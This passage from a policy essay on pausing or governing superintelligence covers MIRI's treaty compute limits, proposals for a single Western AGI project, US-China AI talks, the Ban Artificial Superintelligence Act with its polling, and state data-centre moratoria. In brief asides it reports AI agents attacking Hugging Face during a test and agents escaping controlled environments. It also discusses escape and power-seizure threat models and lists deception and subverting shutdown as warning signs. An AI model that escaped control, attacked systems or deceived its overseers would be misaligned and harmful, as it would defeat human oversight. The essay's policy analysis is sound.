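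A rough calculation shows how this rule would work with the limits on training. If each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, which is a generous assumption, sixteen of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore easily do work that ought to have approval, but it would need a long time to break the outright ban. Linking several hidden clusters would be faster, which is why the search for existing chips matters so much.

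Better algorithms are harder to police than chips. As researchers find more efficient methods, the same 10^24 operations produce a more capable model. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. This could be the most intrusive part of the plan, because researchers can develop banned ideas anywhere, not just in buildings that inspectors can visit.

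The treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could add others. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and each government could also verify the other's activities itself. States that refused to comply would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, the coalition could "disrupt" their projects. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this.

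### Security and racing

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) weighs the effects of merging Western efforts to build AGI into one, which would probably require heavy US government involvement. Hadshar and Davidson call the article a rough research note. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI.

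One suggested advantage of a single project is security, since spies and hackers would have fewer places to attack and a government could concentrate its defences there. The gain may be smaller than it looks if the merged project employs as many people as the separate companies did, since each employee could leak its secrets. A government might also be able to protect several companies as well as it could protect a single project.

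A single project could also end racing within the West. Anthropic would not have to worry about losing time to OpenAI if both worked for the same project. There is a simple reason to want fewer builders as well. If each of *n* projects has an independent chance *p* of creating a system that escapes control, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If five projects each carry an independent 5% risk, the total risk is about 23%. A single project would then be safer unless its risk exceeded 23%. But independence is a strong assumption. Companies use similar methods, so if one has a safe design the others probably do too, and the true total for five projects would fall between 5% and 23%.

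Hadshar and Davidson note that a faster American project might widen the US lead and so reduce racing, or might push China to accelerate. The commission explicitly called for a race, which makes the second outcome more likely under its plan. Centralisation could also slow American work through bureaucracy. People who want a pause would welcome that, while the commission would consider it a failure, so the two groups could support the same merger for opposite reasons.

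### One project, one set of hands

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising Western development is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. When there are several developers, anyone who misuses advanced AI has to contend with others who have similarly powerful systems, and a single project would remove that check.

Putting advanced AI under one body could also weaken domestic checks on power. People who want to seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, many of whom may refuse. Their refusal would matter less if AI could do their jobs. The leader of a national project, or someone who had secretly trained its systems to obey them, might then take over a country with only a few accomplices. This could still happen if several companies were competing, but whoever attempted it would have to make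 sure that nobody else's AI could expose or resist them.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the concern that AI could improve so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government, even if nobody planned it. This would require a very fast acceleration, and the article also lists slower outcomes in which competitors soon catch up.

A joint laboratory spreads power among its members, so its voting rules matter. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty for one. In a related podcast, Forethought compared projects led by the United Nations, a single government, companies and a coalition of states. It also discussed which voting rules might make a US-led coalition workable, and considered Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure. The United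 States is more likely to join a laboratory it controls, but the more votes it has, the less the other members can do to prevent an American president from misusing the laboratory's systems.

### From distrust to a pause

Someone who distrusts every candidate could draw a more radical conclusion:

1. No existing body is trustworthy enough to hold superintelligence.
2. If nobody is trustworthy enough to hold a technology, nobody should build it yet.
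3. So development should pause until somebody is.

Polls can't establish the first premise. When RAND asked Americans whom they would trust most to run advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above", but people can distrust a sound institution or trust a bad one. The technology's possible uses are better support for the premise. We trust governments with armies partly because courts, elections and soldiers' consciences limit how governments can use them, and superintelligence might weaken all of these limits at once.

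The second premise is easier to dispute. If somebody will build superintelligence whatever happens, refusing to choose a builder leaves the choice to chance. A person who trusts nobody fully might then prefer a flawed joint laboratory to a company or a dictatorship. So the argument works only if a halt can last, which people who cite rivalry with China also question.

Under this conclusion, a pause would end when a trustworthy owner exists, whereas most proposals would end it once scientists showed that the new systems were safe. Progress on safety could make finding such an owner more urgent, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys orders is more useful to a tyrant than one that doesn't. Most people who tell pollsters that development should wait until it is safe have probably not considered the need for a trustworthy owner.

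#### The enforcer needs power too

A halt needs an enforcement body that can locate chips, enter data centres and punish states. If no institution is trustworthy enough to control superintelligence, it isn't obvious why one would be trustworthy enough to hold these powers.

The usual reply is that the power to stop something is smaller than the power to build it. A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market but can't manufacture one. A corrupt AI inspectorate could harm people by taking bribes, leaking trade secrets or delaying a useful discovery. But governments could still reform it or leave the treaty, while there might be no way to remove a corrupt owner of superintelligence.

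That reply is right about the worst case, but it understates how much power MIRI's enforcer would need. Intelligence agencies that search for chips and question scientists could spy on other people under the same pretext. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think that risk is greater on the world's current course. Disrupting foreign projects could also start a war if the target were a nuclear state.

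#### Exempting oneself

A worse possibility is that the body enforcing a pause stops everyone except itself from building advanced AI. The pause would then be no different from giving that body a monopoly.

Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids other members to acquire the weapons. The same five hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, where each can veto action against a state that the IAEA reports for a violation. They promised to negotiate disarmament, but more than half a century later they still have their weapons. AI negotiators would have one advantage, because no state has a superintelligence to give up, and it is easier to agree that nobody may build something than to persuade its owners to destroy it.

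Under MIRI's treaty, the United States would find it hard to exempt itself in secret, because Chinese inspectors and spies would be watching for it. Hostility between the two governments gives each a reason to watch the other closely, but it protects much less against an exemption they both want. For example, they might agree that each could run a defence project above the limit, and no third country on the original council could block them.

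Adding members would make it harder to agree on a corrupt exemption. Suppose that a change needs everyone's consent and that each government has an independent 50% chance of accepting such an exemption. Two governments would both accept it 25% of the time, and five would do so about 3% of the time. But adding members would also make good changes harder. If each government has an 80% chance of supporting a necessary tightening of the limit, two would agree 64% of the time and five only 33%. Scher and colleagues favour a small council because they expect AI to change quickly and want the rules to keep up, but a small council would give less protection against collusion.

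The argument from distrust therefore supports an inspectorate if its members are rivals and enough of them must consent to any exemption. A purely national enforcer, such as the department proposed in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would have no rival government on its board.

#### A laboratory with a monopoly

The joint laboratory is a worse option. If it builds superintelligence, it becomes one of the bodies that the first premise rules out, unless its members can restrain one another better than any existing institution does. If outsiders can also build superintelligence, the laboratory doesn't prevent a race. To be the only builder, it would need an inspectorate to stop everyone else, and its members would then control both the laboratory and the inspectorate.

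A more modest laboratory could pass the test if it stayed below the same limit as everyone else and studied how to make AI safe, while a separate body handled inspections. It might help end the pause by producing the evidence that inspectors need. The Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to build cutting-edge systems, so its plan would need a strict limit to pass.

A national project fails most clearly, because the government that builds the system also decides who may use it and when to stop, and the commission proposed the project as a way to win a race.

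### Public trust in a global body

Pollsters don't seem to have asked Americans to choose among these three designs, and the direct evidence on the United Nations is old. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 29% had confidence in the UN to manage AI. That was about the same as for the US federal government but eight points lower than for a research body like CERN, a statistically significant gap. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 also trusted the UN less than they trusted such research bodies.

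Americans may like an international body better if they picture scientists rather than diplomats, which would fit the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, where international scientific organisations ranked first. This preference would help the joint laboratory in a poll, although the argument from distrust counts more heavily against it. But an inspectorate under MIRI's treaty would answer to two governments, and its scientists would mostly carry out politicians' decisions.

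Support for a treaty seems to depend on what the United States would give up, as it did when Fathom asked about international coordination in 2026. Under MIRI's plan, the United States would give up its lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues openly say, and might have to allow Chinese inspectors into its data centres. A poll that mentioned those inspectors would probably show less support than one about "international cooperation", even among people who want a halt.

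A national project avoids that difficulty. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give its project priority, and Americans' high confidence in the military in 2018 might help the project's supporters. But people who trust the military might still not accept a military monopoly on systems that exceed human ability.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Any treaty of the kind MIRI proposes would have to start with the United States and China, which opened formal talks on AI in September 2026. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first exchange during trade negotiations in New York, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement carried by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a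 channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the two countries' talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name does not mean that the two sides are discussing a halt to superintelligence.

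On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, but that they should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). This seems to rule out an inspectorate with power over American companies.

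Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major.

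The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced any results from it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An incident channel could still be useful. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese hospital, Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident before anyone mistook it for a deliberate attack. Regular warnings might also help each side learn to believe the other. But the two governments would report accidents only after they began, and nothing they have announced would limit how capable a model may become or let one country inspect the other's data centres.

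Competition between the United States and China over chips may make inspection harder to arrange later. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to make its own, though he thought it was many years behind. MIRI's plan relies on a supply chain concentrated enough for inspectors to follow new chips from the factory. If China builds a separate supply chain, inspectors will have to count chips in factories that the United States and its allies neither own nor supply.

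## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and trust in the US government

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas), who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). The bill would pause work on the most advanced AI in the United States, ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the rules.

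About two-thirds of likely voters backed the proposal in a poll that month. Nearly as large a share of Americans lack confidence in federal regulation of AI, but this distrust is probably not the main reason the bill has stalled. President Trump opposes slowing AI, Republicans controlled Congress when the bill was introduced, and very few voters choose a candidate because of AI.

### What the pause would cover

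The pause would apply to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to the sponsors' summary of the bill, cited in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Companies could therefore keep training models the size of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which would be illegal to train under the treaty.

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token shows roughly where the line falls. On 1 December 2026 Amazon unveiled Ergo, a model that anyone can download and modify. It uses 55 billion parameters for each token, as reported by Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, so training it would reach the threshold after about 30 trillion tokens:

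6 × (5.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25

At 10^15 operations a second each, 10,000 H100 chips would reach the pause's computing limit in about 12 days, while 50 chips would take more than six years. The pause would therefore affect any company with a large data centre but hardly any university laboratories, and Casar has stressed that it would not affect most AI. Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would MIRI's, so the department would have to keep revising it or rely on other tests.

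### When the pause would end

Stan writes that the pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. AIPI's "ban" would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. The Act's condition is much easier to meet, because a regulator can be ready before anyone knows how to control the next generation of models.

A permanent system of permits would replace the pause. Stan describes the first of its requirements, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) the second and fourth:

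1. A company obtains a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.
2. It submits a plan before it begins development.
3. The department monitors the system at every stage and supervises the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command.
4. The department decides whether the company may release the system to the public.

The Act therefore includes both options that AIPI made voters choose between, first a halt and then mandatory standards. Voters who prefer standards have less reason to oppose this halt than a halt that ends without a regulator in place.

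But the pause's end date would depend heavily on the president, who nominates the head of any cabinet department, and on Congress, which funds the staff. A president could shorten the pause by filling posts quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty for years. The department would not yet exist when the pause began, so at first federal prosecutors, who answer to the same president, would presumably have to stop any company that defied the pause.

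### What the permanent ban would cover

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. The first definition is in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The second is in their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

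| | Announced on 3 September | Introduced on 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones | AI that "exceeds" human performance and capabilities |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Danger to humanity | Able to plan and carry out its disempowerment | Able to destroy or disempower it |

The first version would have permanently banned any system that merely equalled people across many tasks, while the second would let a company with a charter build one. The ban's threshold is still well below the "superhuman AI" of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, which had to exceed the *best* human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither of the sponsors' definitions specifies which humans to compare a system with. The ban could apply to far less capable systems if the standard is an average adult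 than if it is the leading expert in each field.

The part of the definition about danger is hard to apply for a different reason. Nobody can safely test whether a system is able to disempower humanity, so regulators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, which the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Casar added the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". AI companies already use their models in research on the next ones, so this item could restrict their current work.

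Accounts of the bill differ on what would follow if a system showed one of these characteristics. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban such systems, while Stan describes the ability to modify one's own functions as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because almost any chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to play a dishonest character. A ban triggered by every form of deception would therefore cover products that millions of people use. The department would need a much narrower definition, and companies would put heavy pressure on it during the drafting.

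### Penalties and treaties

An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. They compare these punishments to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The voluntary pauses of 2026 carried no penalty for restarting early. Under the Act, an executive who chose to race would risk prison, and no profit to the company could fully compensate for that. But very severe penalties can be hard to use. Officials might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models run in thousands of businesses, and the company's lawyers would know they might hesitate.

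If a company built superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction. This is feasible while the only copies are on the company's computers, but it would be close to impossible for a model like Ergo once people had downloaded it, which is much of why the approval before release matters.

The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. But the American pause would not depend on other countries agreeing, and Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause on those terms.

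### The Data for Progress poll

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal in September 2026. It found 68% in favour and 25% against. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

A simple random sample of 1,300 has a margin of error of 2.7 points, so chance can't explain the overall majority. If Republicans were about a third of the sample, their margin of error would be just under five points, and their support would still be above half. The nine-point gap between the parties is only slightly larger than chance could produce.

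Common Dreams reported the result on 9 September, six days after the sponsors announced the bill and two weeks before they introduced it. Respondents were therefore judging the earlier, broader proposal, which Common Dreams describes as a complete ban on superintelligence and a pause until guardrails are in place. Someone can agree with those aims without having considered the prison terms, the compulsory charters or the cost of a cabinet department that a senator would have to defend in a debate.

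The sponsors' summary on 3 September already included the penalties. Telling voters about them might not reduce support, since many distrust technology executives and might be glad to see them face prison. Others might worry about the power to dissolve companies, especially if an opponent named a company they rely on.

Support was almost the same as in Verasight's 2025 poll on a temporary pause, but opposition was nine points higher, perhaps because a specific bill gives people more to object to or because AI had become more partisan by then. The Act, like Verasight's pause, ends in regulation, so the 68% is good evidence that voters like a halt combined with regulation, but much weaker evidence that they want a halt for its own sake.

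### Confidence in the people who would run it

A Fox News poll in January 2026 found that 63% of respondents lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI. If that poll and the Data for Progress poll describe the same electorate, at least 31% of voters (68 plus 63 minus 100) both backed the Act and lacked confidence in the kind of body it would create. This minimum is rough because the polls were eight months apart, but the overlap is probably substantial. That fits the 2023 AIMS survey, in which people who distrusted governments were, if anything, more supportive of slowing AI.

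In September's AP-NORC survey, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party on the issue. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% said the administration did not take AI's risks seriously enough.

The Reuters/Ipsos answer is mainly about willingness, so hiring better engineers would not change it. A department with excellent scientists could still approve a dangerous model if the president told its secretary to. The sponsors want a board of AI experts to advise the department. This would help make the department more competent, but advisers can't overrule a cabinet secretary.

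Voters also trust other levels of government more than Washington. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from a consumer advocacy group, cites a poll in which voters trusted the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. It also reports a milder preference, with 53% of likely voters trusting state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress. State leaders may be popular partly because they have not yet had to do anything as drastic as halting a company's research. A federal department still has a practical advantage, however people feel about it, because a state could do little about a training run that a company moved to a data centre in another state.

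### Whether trust follows the party in power

Part of the distrust depends on who is president. In the Fox News poll, 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had confidence in federal regulation of AI, compared with no more than 37% of all respondents. If MAGA supporters made up 30% of the sample, for example, at most about 28% of everyone else had confidence. Similarly, pollsters have found for decades that trust in the federal government in general rises among a party's supporters when their candidate wins the White House and falls among the other party's supporters.

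Trust in the government's handling of AI has been low under presidents of both parties. In 2018, during Trump's first term, 27% of Americans had confidence in the federal government to manage AI. In 2023, under President Biden, 63% said that regulators lacked an adequate understanding of emerging technologies. The questions differ, so they can't show a trend, but most of the public was unimpressed in both years and again in 2026. The party in power seems to affect which Americans trust the government on AI more than how many do. In January 2026, with Trump back in office, about four in ten MAGA supporters still did not express confidence.

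Support for the Act does not seem to follow from trust in the current government. Democrats had the least reason to trust an agency under Trump, yet they were the most likely to support the bill. The obvious explanation is that Democrats were judging it as a proposal from the left, while some Republicans were following a president who wants faster AI development. Some Democrats may also have had a future president in mind, or not have considered who would appoint the secretary.

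A different design could make the department less dependent on the president. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed, staggered terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. Supporters of both parties might accept a similar commission for AI for longer than they would accept a cabinet department. It would be slower, and its independence would not be guaranteed, since Trump has removed members of such commissions, including one from the nuclear regulator in 2025.

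The Act would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. He has two years left in office, so unless he changes his mind, his successor will probably appoint the first Secretary of Artificial Intelligence. Opinion about today's administration is a poor guide to how much voters would trust that president.

### The opponents' case

Trump sees AI as a contest between countries. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in the week the bill appeared, adding that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. At the UN he had just repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. On this view the Act is a mistake for two reasons. It would stop American companies while they are ahead, and it would then ask other governments to agree to limits they would have little reason to accept once the United States had stopped.

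Sanders answers that it is irresponsible to let the companies build more advanced products when their own leaders admit they are losing control. That reply is more likely to persuade people who fear loss of control than people who mainly fear Chinese power.

A second objection is to creating new regulators at all. On 1–2 September the members of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the "Carolina Principles" at a meeting hosted by two senior Trump officials. Under the principles, governments should apply each sector's rules to AI rather than create new regulatory bodies for it, according to Forkast. Michael Kratsios, who co-hosted the meeting and heads the White House science office, argued that officials should not treat every new technology "as a first-of-a-kind policy problem".

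Relying on existing regulators makes sense when AI is part of an ordinary product. A medical regulator knows much more about testing a diagnostic tool than a new department would, and two regulators with overlapping powers could delay useful tools. The argument is weaker for the danger that worries Sanders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and no regulator of medicines, banks or aircraft is responsible for inspecting such tests.

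Some people who share the sponsors' fears think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi to end reckless competition. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Both men put more weight on an agreement with China than the Act, which would begin with a unilateral pause.

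Many companies prefer voluntary commitments, but Casar said that letting firms act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He is broadly right about aircraft and medicines, which companies can't sell without official approval. However, regulators in those industries have well-established tests, and no comparable tests yet exist for whether an AI system can deceive its makers or seize power.

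The department's power would worry people who distrust the government. A president who could withhold charters could favour a friendly company or punish one whose chief executive had criticised him. Supporters of the Act who distrust Trump have reason to take this seriously, even if they think an unregulated industry is worse.

### The elections of November 2026

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" and asked for action. He said that during the midterm campaign voters "in every part of this country" had responded well to policies against the advance of AI, Phillips reports.

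Evidence from the 3 November elections only partly supports him. Data centres mattered to many voters, but AI itself ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes. It seems to have mattered most where it affected people's bills and neighbourhoods. Many people fear that humans might lose control of AI, but very few voters based their decision on that fear.

Politicians evidently expect this to change. Possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Maryland Governor Wes Moore, hurried to publish AI plans in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) presents the bill as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive policy, even if this attempt fails.

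### Why a majority has not been enough

#### Few people vote on it

A simple calculation shows why 68% support can be worth so little to a politician. Suppose a share *a* of the Act's supporters and a share *b* of its opponents would choose a candidate because of this issue alone. A candidate who backs the Act then gains, in percentage points of the vote:

68*a* − 25*b*

If 1% on each side would vote on the issue, the candidate gains 0.43 points, which would decide only a very close race. If 3% of opponents but still 1% of supporters would, the candidate loses 0.07 points. Opponents therefore need to be only about 2.7 times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue to cancel out a 43-point lead in the polls. The calculation includes people who would have voted for the same candidate anyway, so the real effects are probably smaller.

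Opponents of a pause have good reasons to be more motivated than supporters. An investor in an AI company stands to lose a fortune, while a supporter benefits from a lower risk of a disaster that may never happen.

#### Party leaders can wait

The fight over state AI laws in late 2025 shows that voters may have little influence on their own party's leaders. Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Steve Scalise, both Republicans, wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Demand Progress, which campaigned against the proposal, found that 70% of Democratic voters wanted their party's leaders in Congress to oppose it and 15% wanted them to support it. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, still avoided taking a position and said the matter had not reached the leadership.

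The campaign opposed a proposal that voters in both parties disliked. It produced more than 61,000 petition actions aimed at Congress, an average of about 114 for each of the 535 members. The petitioners only wanted Congress not to act, which is far easier to achieve than getting it to create a new department.

#### Congress has many places to stop a bill

A bill normally goes first to a committee, whose chair belongs to the majority party and decides whether it gets a hearing. Most bills never get past this stage. On 25 March 2026, the Senate referred an earlier, related bill from Sanders, a moratorium on new data centres, to its Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A bill to create a cabinet department might go to a different committee, but in 2026 that committee would also have had a Republican chair.

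A bill that gets out of committee generally needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The Associated Press considered the Act unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Both lead sponsors are progressives, which makes it easier for Republicans to dismiss the bill, even though 63% of Republican voters supported the proposal. Axios notes that Sanders has found common cause on data centres with Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist. Bannon also signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, so conservative support for the Act is conceivable, although he has no vote in the Senate.

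#### The administration offers something milder

Trump can also point to his own policies. In June 2026 he signed an order that lets AI developers voluntarily share models with the government before release, and in September he announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The voluntary White House Accord came six days after the bill. None of these measures could stop a company that wanted to continue development, but together they let a cautious Republican say the government is acting.

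#### Money

The industry-backed network Leading the Future started with about $100 million. Split evenly, that would have been only about $213,000 for each of the roughly 470 seats in Congress up for election in 2026, but networks like this don't spread their money evenly. Its influence may come mostly from a few expensive contests that other politicians notice. If so, counting the races it won would understate its effect.

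It is hard to tell how much the money mattered for this bill. A Republican senator who agrees with Trump about China would oppose the Act even without donations. Money is more likely to influence members who have no strong view and who hear about the subject much more often from lobbyists than from voters.

### The bill's prospects in 2027

Sanders plans to reintroduce the Act in January 2027, because bills that have not passed expire at the end of each Congress. Whichever party chairs the committees then, he will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto the bill until January 2029. The Act is therefore very unlikely to pass in its present form before the next presidential election.

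The Act's sponsors can cite recent statements from the AI industry. Two days before Sanders's speech, Amodei and OpenAI had each proposed safety conditions that developers would have to meet. Some employees of AI companies go further. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill and said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These endorsements make it harder to present the Act as the work of people who don't understand AI.

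The executives' proposals could also draw support away from the Act. A member of Congress who is worried about AI can now back required tests, or a regulator that stops one unsafe model at a time, and cite industry leaders who support these measures. In September, after incidents in which AI agents escaped from controlled environments, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. Parts of the Act, such as approval before release, could pass in such a bill years before Congress agrees to a general pause. AIPI's June survey suggests that voters would be content with this, since most supported required safety tests even after reading the arguments against them.

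## Data-centre moratoria and local support for delay

Sanders' bills have stalled in Congress, but the governors of New York and Texas have delayed part of the AI industry's expansion. In July and August 2026, they used state agencies' existing powers to stop approvals of large new data centres. These orders slow construction, though, and a company that can't build in one state can try another, so they are a poor guide to whether a pause on advanced AI would work.

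### How many people object

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 49% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. More people were strongly opposed (31%) than were supportive. The survey, from February and March 2026, had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

Other polls found more opposition. A Gallup poll in March found 71% opposed, according to *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), which criticises the state's moratorium and appeared in the libertarian magazine Reason. The Economist/YouGov poll of late May found 60% opposed. Annenberg's neutral option probably accounts for much of the difference, since among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in the Annenberg survey and 71% in the Economist/YouGov poll.

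### New York's change of mind

In May 2026 Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, said she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" (WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026)). In June the legislature passed a moratorium on data centres that use at least 20 megawatts. The same month, the town board of East Fishkill adopted a three-year moratorium after residents objected to a proposed one-gigawatt site, which could have been the largest in the state (WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026)).

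Hochul signed an executive order on 14 July. It halts state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more until officials finish studying their effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Local permitting can continue, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research are exempt, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

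The legislature's bill is stricter than Hochul's order. It covers smaller sites and would make data centres produce their own energy, some of it renewable. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that Hochul had not signed or vetoed the data-centre bill by 23 November. She has until the end of the year to decide.

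Voters supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one in an August poll by Siena University. In September, 63% said they would not want a data centre near their part of the state even after the moratorium ended.

A similar proposal failed in Maine. The legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it because it did not exempt a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed and needed the jobs (Associated Press' *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor* (2026)).

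### Two pauses in Texas

Texas had courted data centres, but on 3 August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to audit every project seeking a connection to the main state grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs that grid, immediately paused approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. It also paused its first group study of large power users. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

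The grid pause had large gaps. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that the pause did not affect operating data centres. The Texas Tribune (2026) adds that some new sites can avoid the grid by generating their own power, and that El Paso, where companies have been building several large data centres, is outside ERCOT's territory.

How much construction the pause held up is also unclear. In August the queue for connections contained more than 1,800 projects requesting a total of over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. But developers don't build every project they request power for, and the chair of the Public Utility Commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that by September ERCOT had put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top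 tier and had excluded 373 others from its study.

The audit did get companies to provide information. By June, only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier state survey about their water and power use. The audit had more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects it covered had responded by 3 December (KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026)). Only six projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers. The two groups are not identical, and the audited projects also risked losing their grid connection if they didn't comply. A regulator that could refuse permission to train an AI model would have similar leverage.

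The permit pause was less orderly. In October campaigners noticed that the environmental agency was still approving some construction permits, and the agency responded by suspending them and shutting down its automated filing system. On 13 November, ten days after Abbott lost his re-election race, his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. The agency resumed issuing permits, although ERCOT's findings were not due until 10 December. One of the first went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. As of 28 November, the National Law Review had found no sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause.

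A pause that ends when a review is complete gives power to whoever decides what "complete" means. An AI pause that lasted until scientists had proved the next systems safe would have the same weakness, and the companies waiting to resume would have far more money at stake.

### Why officials acted

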